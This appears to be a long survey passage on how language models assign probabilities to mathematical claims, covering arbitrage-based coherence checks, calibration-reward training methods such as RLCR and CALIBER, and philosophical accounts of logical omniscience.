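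Measuring how far credences are from being coherent is much more informative than counting how many are exactly coherent. Dies and colleagues checked credences from probes and found that at most 0.206% of statement pairs were exactly coherent for any model and subject. They allowed an error of only one part in a hundred million, so even a model with excellent credences would fail.

### From small checks to the full check

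A set of credences can be incoherent even when every pair in it is coherent. Let a, b and c be whole numbers that a model has not computed, and suppose it gives a credence of 0.8 to each of the claims "a + b is odd", "b + c is odd" and "a + c is odd". Any two of these claims can be true or false in any combination, so no bet on only two of them guarantees a profit. But at most two of the three can be true, because the three sums add up to 2(a + b + c), which is even. A bettor who sells the model a $1 ticket on each claim for 80 cents therefore receives $2.40 and pays out at most $2.

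The single-author preprint *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) arranges arbitrage checks in a ladder. On rung k, the bettor may combine at most k related claims in one set of bets. The guaranteed profit never falls from one rung to the next, and on the last rung it equals the full arbitrage profit. For a fixed k, the number of sets of at most k claims grows only polynomially with the total number of claims, so a computer can check them all in polynomial time.

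Fully checking whether a set of credences is coherent is NP-complete. This means that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly, and that no polynomial-time method for it exists unless P = NP. The check is hard because it includes the satisfiability problem, which in turn includes 3-SAT. If a reasoner gives a credence of 1 to each of several logical formulas, the credences are coherent only if all the formulas can be true together, and deciding that is the satisfiability problem. Verifying a solution is easier because, if k credences are coherent, some distribution over at most k + 1 combinations of truth values agrees with them, and anyone who is given that distribution can check the sums.

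Coherence can be easy to achieve even if it is hard to check, so Dragonevskiy goes too far in concluding that any reasoner with limited resources can be coherent only up to some rung. A reasoner could pick "true" or "false" at random for each basic claim and work out every compound claim from those choices. Its credences, all 0 or 1, would be perfectly coherent and take almost no computation, but they would be useless. Coherence is hard to achieve when the credences must also respect what the reasoner knows. If the random choices must make a given list of formulas true, the reasoner has to solve the satisfiability problem.

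### Perfect prediction of a mixed corpus

Dragonevskiy's other main theorem is about training on text by people who disagree. Suppose half of a corpus comes from an author who asserts a claim φ and half from an author who denies it. Each usually writes in their own style, so a text in the first style comes from the first author with probability (1 + ρ)/2. A model that predicts the corpus perfectly will continue with φ with probability (1 + ρ)/2 after a text in the first style and (1 − ρ)/2 after a text in the second.

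For example, let φ be the true claim that 0.999… equals 1, which textbooks assert and forum posts deny. If ρ = 0.6, the model gives φ a probability of 0.8 in textbook style and 0.2 in forum style. A bettor can sell the model a ticket on φ for 80 cents in textbook style and buy one from it for 20 cents in forum style. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 60 cents (0.3 per unit staked) whether or not φ is true. More data would not help, because the model already predicts perfectly.

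The model's predictions about what an author will write next are not irrational, because style is evidence about who is writing. If the tickets paid on what the author will write next, the two tickets would concern different texts, and the bettor would have no guaranteed profit.

The reply fails for tickets whose payout depends on whether φ is true. Dragonevskiy argues that the style of a question is no evidence about φ, because the user chooses it freely. This holds when a tester picks one claim and rewrites it in both styles. If the model's credence follows the style, the tester can then set that credence by choosing the style. The argument doesn't hold in every case, because people may be more likely to write true claims than false ones in the style of a textbook theorem, and a model that cannot check a claim could reasonably take that into account.

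The theorem describes pure text prediction, but developers train chat models further, so experiments are needed to determine whether deployed models have the problem. Dragonevskiy tested four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on questions in English and Russian about capitals, mountains, rivers and invented facts. Within a single format, the median arbitrage profit was at most 0.024, below the 0.05 that Dragonevskiy had set in advance as worth pursuing. Bets on the same claim across the English and Russian formats had average profits of 0.02 to 0.15.

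That comparison came after the planned test had failed, and it fits the theorem but doesn't confirm it, since a model could simply be worse at one language. The low medians should also be read with caution, because the two larger Qwen models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, and such extreme probabilities pass many checks automatically. In the largest Qwen model, median profits on bets about negation and rewording were 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, but 0 for capital cities. Dragonevskiy also fine-tuned small models against such bets, which made the models much harder to exploit.

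### Bets by a tester and bets by every efficient trader

In all these studies, a tester picks a finite set of bets and places them at one moment. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the logical induction criterion as weaker than the classical Dutch book conditions because it allows any finite loss. A logical inductor could assign probability 0.3 to "n is prime" and 0.8 to "n is composite" today and still satisfy the criterion, as long as such errors disappear over time.

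The criterion is stricter in another way because its traders can also learn from results. If a model gives 0.5 to every claim of the form "this program prints an even number" and 0.5 to every negation, it passes the negation check. But if the programs always print even numbers, a trader who notices the pattern can exploit the model. Checking credences against one another cannot reveal this fault, because the evidence for it is in the programs' outputs.

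A bettor on Dragonevskiy's ladder may combine only a few claims at a time, while a logical inductor's traders may combine as many as they have time to list but must find the profitable combination in polynomial time. A trader that uses the rule about three sums could exploit the credences of 0.8 in every new triple of numbers, so a logical inductor must eventually stop assigning such credences.

If a language model's credences in "prime" and "composite" add up to 1.1 for every large number, a bettor can make a guaranteed profit again and again, because the model's weights stay fixed. A test on 1,000 numbers can show whether the average excess over 1 shrinks when the model has more time to reason, as a logical inductor's would over time.

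### Checks on mathematical claims

The studies above concern events and everyday facts. Existing tests on mathematics mostly record answers instead of credences. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, asked nine models whether each of 103 Lean-verified theorems was true, in the standard wording and in equivalent ones. Among 43 theorems that every model got right in the standard wording, rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer at least once for 4.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5's for 41.9%.

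These rates don't measure how far the models' credences moved, or how much a bettor could win against them. All the theorems are also true, so a model that always said "true" would look perfectly consistent. It is also easy to change a statement's meaning when rewording it. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 rewordings of one type and found that 47% had changed the meaning. Their opening example, probably by mistake, pairs "√x > 0 for every real x" with "0 ≤ √x", which differ at x = 0.

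Other tests come closer to checking whether a model's claims are consistent with each other. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023) describes one that replaces part of a nested sum with the model's own answer to that part and checks whether the final answer stays the same. *VAR-MATH* (2025) gives a model up to five numerical versions of the same problem and awards credit only if it solves them all. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models grading formal proofs marked a step as an error in one place and accepted the same kind of step elsewhere.

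A tester can use these ideas to check a model's credences by asking for the probability of each claim in a separate conversation. Here U is the claim that a certain program prints an even number for every input from 1 to 20.

| Relation | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is true | N leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3 | The three credences add up to 1 |
| Implication | If 6 divides N, so does 3 | The credence for 6 is at most the credence for 3 |
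| Universal claim and instance | U, and "the output for 7 is even" | The credence in U is at most the credence in the instance |
| Universal claim and all instances | U and its 20 instances | The doubt about U is at most the sum of the doubts about the instances |
| Three linked claims | a + b, b + c and a + c are odd | The three credences add up to at most 2 |

Suppose a model gives 0.99 to each of the 20 instances. The doubts add up to 0.2, so its credence in U should be at least 0.8. If it gives U only 0.6, a bettor can buy a ticket on U, sell one on each instance, and gain at least 20 cents in every case. This is a profit of only about 0.01 per unit staked across the 21 tickets. A tester should also report the gap of 0.2, because profit per unit makes errors that involve many claims look small. For a conjecture about all whole numbers, usually only the upper limit is useful, since infinitely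 many small doubts can add up to more than 1.

The same example yields a conditional check. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) asks how much a successful special case should increase confidence in a conjecture. Since U implies that the output for 7 is even,

P(U given that the output for 7 is even) = P(U) / P(the output for 7 is even).

If a model's credence is 0.6 in U and 0.8 in the instance that the output for 7 is even, its credence in U given that instance should be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A tester can tell the model in a new conversation that the output for 7 is even and check whether it gives U a credence of about 0.75.

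Another good check would be to add up a model's confidence in conflicting answers to one calculation. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, put each of 1,500 factual questions to a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model 16 times and asked how confident it was in each reply. Its stated confidence in the different answers to one question should have added up to 1, but the total differed from 1 by 5 on average, because the model was nearly certain of each reply when it gave it. The same test could be run on long multiplications that the model often gets wrong.

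In mathematics, unlike with stock returns, the relation between two claims can be as hard to see as the truth of the claims themselves. By Wilson's theorem, a whole number n greater than 1 is prime exactly when n divides (n − 1)! + 1, where (n − 1)! is the product of all positive whole numbers below n. Someone who doesn't know the theorem can sensibly give these two claims different credences, so the tester should also ask for a credence in the equivalence. If that credence is e, the credences in the two claims may differ by at most 1 − e. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to "n is prime" and 0.8 to the claim about (n − 1)! + 1. These credences are inconsistent with a credence of 0.95 in the equivalence, because their difference exceeds the limit by 0.45, and a bettor can make 0.15 per unit staked if the model gives all three.

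The claims must also be too hard for the model to settle in the time allowed. A model that can run code will correctly assign a probability of 0 or 1 to each claim about N or the program, and those answers are automatically coherent. For harder claims, a tester should ask each question in several wordings, as Potash did, and report accuracy alongside coherence.

Coherence is the only test available today for a model's credences in open conjectures. If P = NP, then some proof method gives every contradictory propositional formula a short proof that it is contradictory. A coherent model's credence that such a method exists must therefore be at least as high as its credence that P = NP, whether or not P = NP turns out to be true.

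## Training models to be calibrated and coherent

Developers can compute calibration error and arbitrage profit automatically, so they can train models to reduce them. The usual training of reasoning models ignores both measures and gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A model therefore gets the same reward whether it adds "I am 95% sure" or "I am 30% sure" to its answer. If it admits ignorance it receives 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right receives 0.1 on average. Mehul Damani, who helped develop an alternative, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that this training gives a model "no incentive to express uncertainty or say I don't know".

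Such training can also raise confidence too far. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024 problems. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, although the trained model still solved fewer than half of them.

### How a scoring rule changes the reward

A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true credence. The Brier score is proper. If the true credence is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

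p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, so the score is lowest at q = p. With a true credence of 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, and stating 0.9 gives 0.33.

The Brier score would be a bad reward by itself, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with the usual reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

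R = C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its true chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it always does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score is a proper rule, but it does not work here because it can reward deliberately wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and the logarithmic score is added, a model that states its true chance p of being right earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. This is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65, so an honest best guess with a 60% chance of being right would earn less than a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. A larger reward for correct answers would narrow this range but not eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

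Damani and colleagues note that a model's answer is either right or wrong once given, but a predictor with limited computation can still be unsure which. On a mathematics problem this uncertainty is logical, so their method, RLCR, trains a model to report its logical uncertainty.

### Results of RLCR on mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 problems with numerical answers. For each problem, the model wrote 32 replies, each with a solution, an analysis of what might be wrong with it and a confidence. The training reinforced replies whose reward was above the average for that problem. The results below are averages over the problem sets GSM8K, MATH-500 and Big-Math.

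| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Correct answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. However, always stating 72.7% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.20, so its score of 0.17 reflects only a little knowledge of which answers were right. The warm-up on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1 helped considerably with this, but it reduced accuracy on questions outside mathematics from 50.9% to 43.8%.

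The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. In a parallel experiment with questions about short texts, asking a conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. An RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an error of 0.09. RLCR also made confidence more coherent. On questions like those in training, the model's confidence in conflicting answers added up to about 1. On other questions the total exceeded 1, but was closer to 1 than after conventional training.

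The method does not always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a lightly tuned attempt to train Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a similar reward. After 437 steps, average stated confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Confidence probably stayed high because the training compares replies to the same question, and if nearly all of them state the same confidence, the comparison cannot show that a different number would have earned more.

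### Whether the gains reach harder problems

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR, but reported results for each set of problems separately. The last column below shows the Brier score the same answers would get if every answer had a confidence of 0.65.

| Problems | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score at a constant 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 90% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
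| Big-Math (as in training) | 66% | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| MATH-500 | 57% | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| AMC 2023 (contest) | 55% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| AIME 2024 (harder contest) | 7% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The values in the last two columns are almost the same. The model had apparently learned little more than its success rate on the training problems, and it was about as confident on AIME, where it solved 2 of 30 problems, as on school problems. Its low calibration error on Big-Math is therefore weak evidence that it could recognise a hard problem.

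Lee and Lee propose that the model state a confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Their reward penalizes the squared gap between the two when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This reduced the calibration error on AIME to 0.45, but the error on GSM8K was 0.25, no better than with RLCR. The extra terms also make the reward slightly improper, so for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the reward is highest when the model states a confidence of about 0.47. Some of the improvement on AIME may therefore come from lower confidence overall.

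Stronger models benefit more. When Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error was 0.03 on Big-Math and 0.07 on GSM8K, so its confidence rose on the easier problems. Ma and colleagues tested the same model on contest problems after three kinds of training. Each cell in the table shows accuracy, then calibration error.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
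| Correct answers only | 88.0%, 0.105 | 40.0%, 0.515 | 28.3%, 0.593 |
| RLCR | 90.2%, 0.051 | 32.8%, 0.224 | 24.1%, 0.134 |
| Separate rewards (DCPO) | 90.2%, 0.049 | 41.6%, 0.188 | 28.3%, 0.130 |

Much of the improvement carried over to harder problems, though the errors on AIME remained large. RLCR also lost accuracy there, but each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 2024 loss is about two problems per attempt.

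Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict during training. They prove that for an overconfident model, the adjustment that raises accuracy fastest also tends to worsen calibration. The conflict may be milder than their proof suggests, because the proof doesn't account for higher accuracy itself reducing overconfidence. The proof is compatible with the p² result for RLCR, which concerns the best possible model and not how training reaches it.

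DCPO applies the correctness reward only to the solution tokens and a calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The target confidence is a weighted average of whether this answer was right and the fraction of eight sampled answers that were right. DCPO penalises the absolute distance from this target, which is not a proper scoring rule. If the two parts are weighted equally and the model cannot tell which of its answers are right, it minimises its expected penalty by stating 0.8 for a problem that it solves 60% of the time. The good results on AIME are therefore evidence for separating the rewards, but a squared penalty might have worked better.

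### Separate targets before and after thinking

A model's chance of solving a problem differs from the chance that a particular finished answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state both. The target for the estimate it gives before thinking is the share of its sampled replies to that problem that are correct. The target for the estimate it gives after thinking is 1 if that reply is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward for each estimate is based on its squared error, and the model also gets a reward for correct answers. If both estimates were perfectly calibrated, their averages would be equal, as the martingale property requires.

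Training everything at once failed, because the confidence before thinking collapsed to a handful of values. All replies to a problem share the same target for this estimate, so it produced much smaller differences in reward than correctness did. Finlay and colleagues solved this by first training only the early estimate, for 400 of 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one. They also tried swapping the two targets. These are the results on new problems from Big-Math, with calibration error followed by Brier score:

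| Training | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.211, 0.210 | 0.162, 0.166 |
| RLCR | 0.092, 0.142 | 0.029, 0.110 |
| CALIBER | 0.028, 0.130 | 0.022, 0.115 |
| CALIBER with swapped targets | 0.024, 0.126 | 0.087, 0.127 |

CALIBER clearly improved on RLCR for the smaller model but not for the larger one, where RLCR had the better Brier score. Swapping the targets slightly helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one, so the mathematics results give only mixed support for matching each estimate to its own target. On three sets of science and trivia questions, the matched targets gave a lower calibration error in all six comparisons. Finlay and colleagues did not test harder mathematics. They also used the Big-Math test problems to choose which version of each model to report, which makes all the methods look slightly better than they are.

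### Training away drift

Kim and colleagues train with a loss that does not require correct answers. It is meant to reduce the drift they had found when a model writes a list of answers to one question. They run the model several times and average its probabilities at an early position in the list and at a later one (up to the sixth). They then adjust the model so that the early average moves towards the later one. They prove that if these averages differ by at most ε in KL divergence, the remaining expected drift is at most a constant times √ε.

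Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on common-sense questions, and drift fell substantially on all three question sets they tested. With five sampled answers in the prompt, calibration error fell from 0.197 to 0.067 on common-sense questions and from 0.126 to 0.085 on science questions, but rose from 0.128 to 0.157 on a general knowledge test. The mixed results are unsurprising, because a model that is equally sure of the same wrong answer at every position has no drift to remove. They did not apply this training to mathematics.

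### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained models against an adversary that looks for profitable bets. In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained to judge claims whose truth was known, with a penalty equal to the largest profit the adversary could guarantee. The adversary could combine bets on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in English and Russian. For credences p in a claim and p′ in its negation, the penalty was |p + p′ − 1|/2.

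The median profit from negation bets was 0.331 after training on facts alone and 0.003 with the penalty. But two of the four runs became coherent by giving credences that no longer tracked the truth, and they did no better than chance on questions that required linking two comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. The model either gave every claim a credence of 0.5 or gave extreme credences that were consistent with each other but mostly unrelated to the facts.

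The second experiment added a Brier score on claims of known truth and gave the betting penalty less weight. The figures for the two trained versions are averages over ten runs.

| Measure | Before training | Facts only | With bets and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, claim and negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit, English and Russian | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit, transitivity (untrained) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
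| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Eight of the ten runs were stable. Transitivity bets involve three claims, such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C". The bettor never used these bets in training, but profits from them fell in all ten runs. Training on facts alone had raised those profits. In the first experiment, by contrast, profits from bets on "and" stayed roughly the same as before training.

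The Brier score alone reduced the profit from negation bets to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit from bets across languages, so the improvement across languages came from the bettor. In a further test, a small network had to find the genuine bets itself among decoys, and it learned to put 75% of its stakes on genuine ones. This ability matters for ordinary text, where nobody can list all the related claims in advance.

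With a 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs collapsed. Four more runs with a weaker betting penalty or more weight on the Brier score all stayed stable, so the settings probably need adjusting for each model size.

### Coherence through dogmatism

The larger Qwen models had looked coherent before this training partly because their credences were so extreme. Dragonevskiy measured extremity on a scale from 0, for a credence of 0.5, to 1, for complete certainty. Even the 10th percentile for the 7-billion-parameter model was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type of bet. A score of 0.70 corresponds to a credence of about 0.95 or 0.05. The model was also nearly certain about claims involving invented things, which it could not know.

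Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These credences are coherent, so no Dutch book can reveal the mistake.

Calibration has the opposite weakness, since a forecaster can achieve it by always stating the base rate. For comparison, Finlay and colleagues trained one 30-billion-parameter model with a simplified version of a method called CoCA, and it came very close to doing this. Its calibration error was 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It answered 82.8% of the problems correctly, and its Brier score was 0.143, about the same as the 0.142 it would have scored by stating 82.8% every time.

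Calibration and coherence together are not enough. A model that gives every number the base rate of primes as its probability of being prime, and the complementary probability of being composite, is calibrated and coherent even if it cannot tell primes from composites. A model that can tell them apart can earn a better Brier score.

RLCR, RL-ARC, DCPO and CALIBER all train a model's confidence in its own answers to mathematics problems. Their results do not show whether the model would also give a sensible credence to a claim proposed by someone else. Dragonevskiy trained credences in claims, but the claims were about capitals, mountains and similar subjects. A mathematical version could apply the Brier score to claims that a computer can check, and the betting penalty to both those claims and open conjectures.

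## Whether language models answer the logical omniscience problem

An answer to the problem of logical omniscience has to allow some doubt about theorems without allowing every possible error. Language models meet the first requirement because they are not certain of every theorem, but so does a person who guesses at random. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring criticize earlier proposals for either replacing omniscience with another impossible demand or giving up all logical competence.

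### Weaker axioms

Hacking proposed in 1967 to replace logical possibility with personal possibility, where a claim is personally possible for anyone who doesn't know it is false. Someone who has not multiplied 487 by 629 can treat both 306,323 and 306,423 as possible products, and can give each a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

Hacking's idea of personal possibility explains why doubt about a theorem can be reasonable, but he deliberately put no rules on it. Someone could therefore be certain that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, and still doubt that the match is off. Hacking hoped that betting with a bookmaker who knows no more logic than the client would constrain such beliefs somewhat. Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that people would then count as rational as long as they had not noticed their own incoherence.

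Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, wanted to account for learning that a theory implies something. The standard example is Einstein's discovery in 1915 that general relativity explains a shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the shift for decades, so observing it could not raise anyone's credence in the theory; the new information was that the theory implied it.

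Garber treats "the theory implies the shift" as an ordinary claim that can have any credence. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.3 in the theory and 0.4 in the implication, and would give the implication 0.8 if the theory were true. The physicist should raise the credence in the theory to 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 0.6 after discovering the implication.

Garber limits credences to the sentences relevant to the problem, but includes everything that "and", "or" and "not" can build from them. Eells pointed out that Garber's reasoner must therefore be certain of some logical truths too complicated for anyone to recognise. Haim Gaifman (2004) avoids this by using a limited set of sentences that need not include every combination, and the reasoner has to respect only the implications that can be derived within the set. This is more realistic, but somebody has to choose the set, and people often introduce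 new concepts halfway through a proof.

All three accounts say which combinations of credences are acceptable. None explains why a remote digit of pi should get 0.1 for each value.

### Impossible worlds

In the usual model of belief, a person believes whatever is true in every world they consider possible. Jaakko Hintikka suggested in 1975 that these worlds could include logically impossible ones. A person's credence in a claim is then the total probability they give to the worlds where it is true. Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic can give a probability of 0.95 to worlds where Goldbach's conjecture holds and 0.05 to worlds where it fails, even if the axioms settle the question.

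If every impossible world is allowed, the model places no limits on credences. It seems natural to exclude worlds that contain an obvious mistake, but Skipper and Bjerring show that this brings omniscience back. Suppose a proof leads from A to B in 1,000 obvious steps, through S₁, S₂ and so on. If credence may never fall across an obvious step,

Cr(A) ≤ Cr(S₁) ≤ Cr(S₂) ≤ … ≤ Cr(B),

where Cr is the credence in a claim. Anyone who is certain of A must then be certain of B.

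This argument doesn't apply to a rule with some tolerance. If credence may fall by up to 0.001 at each obvious step, someone certain of A must give at least 0.99 to a conclusion ten steps away, but can give any credence to one 1,000 steps away. To construct such credences, take 1,000 equally probable worlds in which A is true, and let the first contain an obvious mistake at step 1, the second at step 2 and so on. Every world contains a mistake, but the reasoner doesn't know at which step. Similarly, a mathematician can be confident in each line of a long proof but less confident in the whole. This leaves open how large the tolerance should be.

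Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, objects that impossible worlds misdescribe ordinary mistakes. A chess player who knows how every piece moves makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player already knew every fact that an explanation of the checkmate would include. It is hard to say what impossible situation the player had in mind, since no particular move in the sequence seemed illegal or harmless. Schwarz concludes that the player had the information but failed to put it together.

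### Divided minds

Robert Stalnaker uses only possible worlds and explains apparent ignorance of logic in two ways. One is that people may be unsure about words rather than facts. In Schwarz's example, someone in a T-shirt is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but says "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". The two temperatures are the same, so the person is unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale.

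Another proposal is that a mind may be divided into fragments that hold different information. A person can have every premise of an argument and miss the conclusion because the premises are in different fragments. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* (Fleisher, 2021) applies this idea to the problem of old evidence, which Garber was trying to solve.

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that even combining the two explanations fails. Schwarz finds fragmentation promising but too crude. People can often combine any two or three of the relevant facts but fail to combine seven or eight, which a simple division into fragments doesn't explain. Schwarz thinks a proper account has to describe how reasoners store and retrieve information.

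Language models fit this diagnosis quite well. In the arithmetic experiments with probes, a model's activations contained the correct digit in many cases where its answer was wrong. A chain of thought can also turn a wrong answer into a right one without outside information. But this resemblance does not explain which facts a model will combine.

### Limited steps and the cost of thinking

In Skipper and Bjerring's account, a reasoner can take at most n inference steps. If B follows from A within n steps, a reasoner with a credence of 0.7 in A can reach a credence of at least 0.7 in B. Before the reasoning, their credence in B can be anything. This doesn't require logical omniscience, because a reasoner limited to five steps may be able to get from A to B and from B to C, but not from A to C, which can take ten.

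The budget resembles a limit on thinking tokens. However, reasoning in this framework only adds claims to each world and never removes a world, so it can't lower the credence in an ordinary mathematical claim. If someone gives "N is prime" a credence of 0.7 and then finds a factor, their credence in "N is composite" can rise to 1 while their credence in "N is prime" stays at 0.7.

Pettigrew fills this gap by having reasoning rule worlds out. In one example, someone has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B", and then works out that A and B are not both true. One set of probabilities that fits the initial credences is:

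| World | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The new credences are 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". Pettigrew proves that a reasoner is open to a Dutch book if its plan for revising credences does not have this form.

Pettigrew also uses I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information to explain when ignorance of logic is irrational. A reasoner should think further whenever the expected improvement in later decisions outweighs the effort of thinking. Suppose someone wins $10 for judging correctly whether 487 × 629 = 306,323 and loses $10 for judging wrongly. With a credence of 0.7, answering "true" at once has an expected value of 0.7 × $10 − 0.3 × $10 = $4. Doing the multiplication guarantees $10, so it is worth $6. With a credence of 0.99, the multiplication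 is worth only 20 cents.

This account largely provides the allowance for the effort of thinking that Savage asked about. It also explains why a logic teacher has less excuse than a first-year student for doubting a standard law of logic. A being that could think without effort ought to be logically omniscient, but a limited reasoner has to estimate what further thinking would achieve, and that estimate also takes thinking. Pettigrew leaves open how reasoning rules out a world, and suggests that Skipper and Bjerring's account could explain this.

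Coherence may be a poor guide for a reasoner who cannot fully achieve it. *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* (Staffel, 2017) extends Bayesian models to show that non-ideal reasoners do not always do best by forming new credences as an ideal reasoner would. The attempt to repair GPT-4o-mini's forecasts met a similar problem in practice, since making a few answers coherent did not reliably make them more accurate.

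### A norm, a description or a device

An answer to the logical omniscience problem could be a norm for how a limited reasoner should assign credences, a description of how limited reasoners do assign them, or a device that produces good credences. These are separate achievements, because a norm might be impossible to follow in practice and a device might work without anyone knowing why.

Pettigrew offers a norm, whereas Skipper and Bjerring mainly describe what a reasoner can infer. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago objected that this framework leaves out what the reasoner should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory shouldn't require a reasoner to make every inference it can, because most would be useless. That is fair, but their account then needs something like Pettigrew's rule to pick out the useful ones.

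Logical induction provides both a norm (the criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues) and an algorithm that satisfies it, though the algorithm is theoretical and impractical to run. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) aims more broadly for a decision theory that accounts for the resources that computation uses. It adds that even researchers who had defined the best decision rule might still have to design an algorithm for it.

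A language model could provide a method for assigning credences to logical claims, but how it assigns them doesn't show that they are right, so it can't provide the norm for judging them. Developers who train a model with the Brier score apply such a norm, but they have to choose it before training.

It is less clear whether a model could supply a description. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare four approaches to modelling agents that are not logically omniscient. In one of them, algorithmic knowledge, an agent knows whatever its own algorithm can work out, which fits a language model naturally. But describing a model by its billions of weights would explain very little. Schwarz wants a description that does not depend on the details of a particular reasoner's design, and notes that a simple one might not exist.

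### The case for a practical answer

A language model can give a credence for almost any mathematical sentence someone can write down. One forward pass takes a known amount of computation, and more thinking often improves the answer. A user can direct this computation at a chosen conjecture, which the logical induction algorithm does not allow. A model also produces credences, whereas most of the philosophical accounts start with a reasoner who already has them.

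Explicit representations of logical uncertainty are very hard to build. Huang assigns credences by listing the kinds of world that a logical language can describe. With a single relation, such as "less than", and descriptions of only two individuals at a time, the list has 2^512 entries, or more than 10^154. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang 2020) represents sentences as vectors, but the number of dimensions grows just as fast. A language model avoids such lists by learning which features of a sentence matter.

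*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that any computable set of beliefs about logic must leave something out, because a theory has more consequences than any system can store. This is a reason not to ask too much of language models. Human mathematicians nevertheless seem to handle uncertainty about mathematics about as well as uncertainty about the world. If their credences are good enough to guide research without satisfying any known formal standard, a model's could be too.

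The argument succeeds only if the credences are better than simple alternatives. A program that answers 0.5 to everything also takes little compute and covers every sentence. In the calibration tests, some models did usefully better than a constant guess and others did worse, so the argument has to be made separately for each model and kind of claim.

### The case for imitation

The opposing argument is that a model's credences copy the way people talk about mathematics. Lin and colleagues warned that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street use this to distinguish calibrated outputs from real credences, and they do not count a model's reports of its own confidence as evidence that it has credences. A high credence in the Exponential Time Hypothesis before its refutation could have come from such copying.

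Dependence on wording supports the charge, because a model that gives different credences to two obviously equivalent statements is apparently responding to something besides their content. Also, no theorem bounds a model's errors on mathematical claims in general or guarantees that more thinking will reduce them.

The reply to the objection that models only copy experts is that a model can either repeat the number experts usually give or learn to do what experts do when they judge a new claim. Repeating a number does not help with the output of a newly written program. If a model's credences about such programs are well calibrated and separate true claims from false ones, the model has learned something about programs, even if it learned it from human text. Training on checked answers also gives the model a target that does not depend on what people believe.

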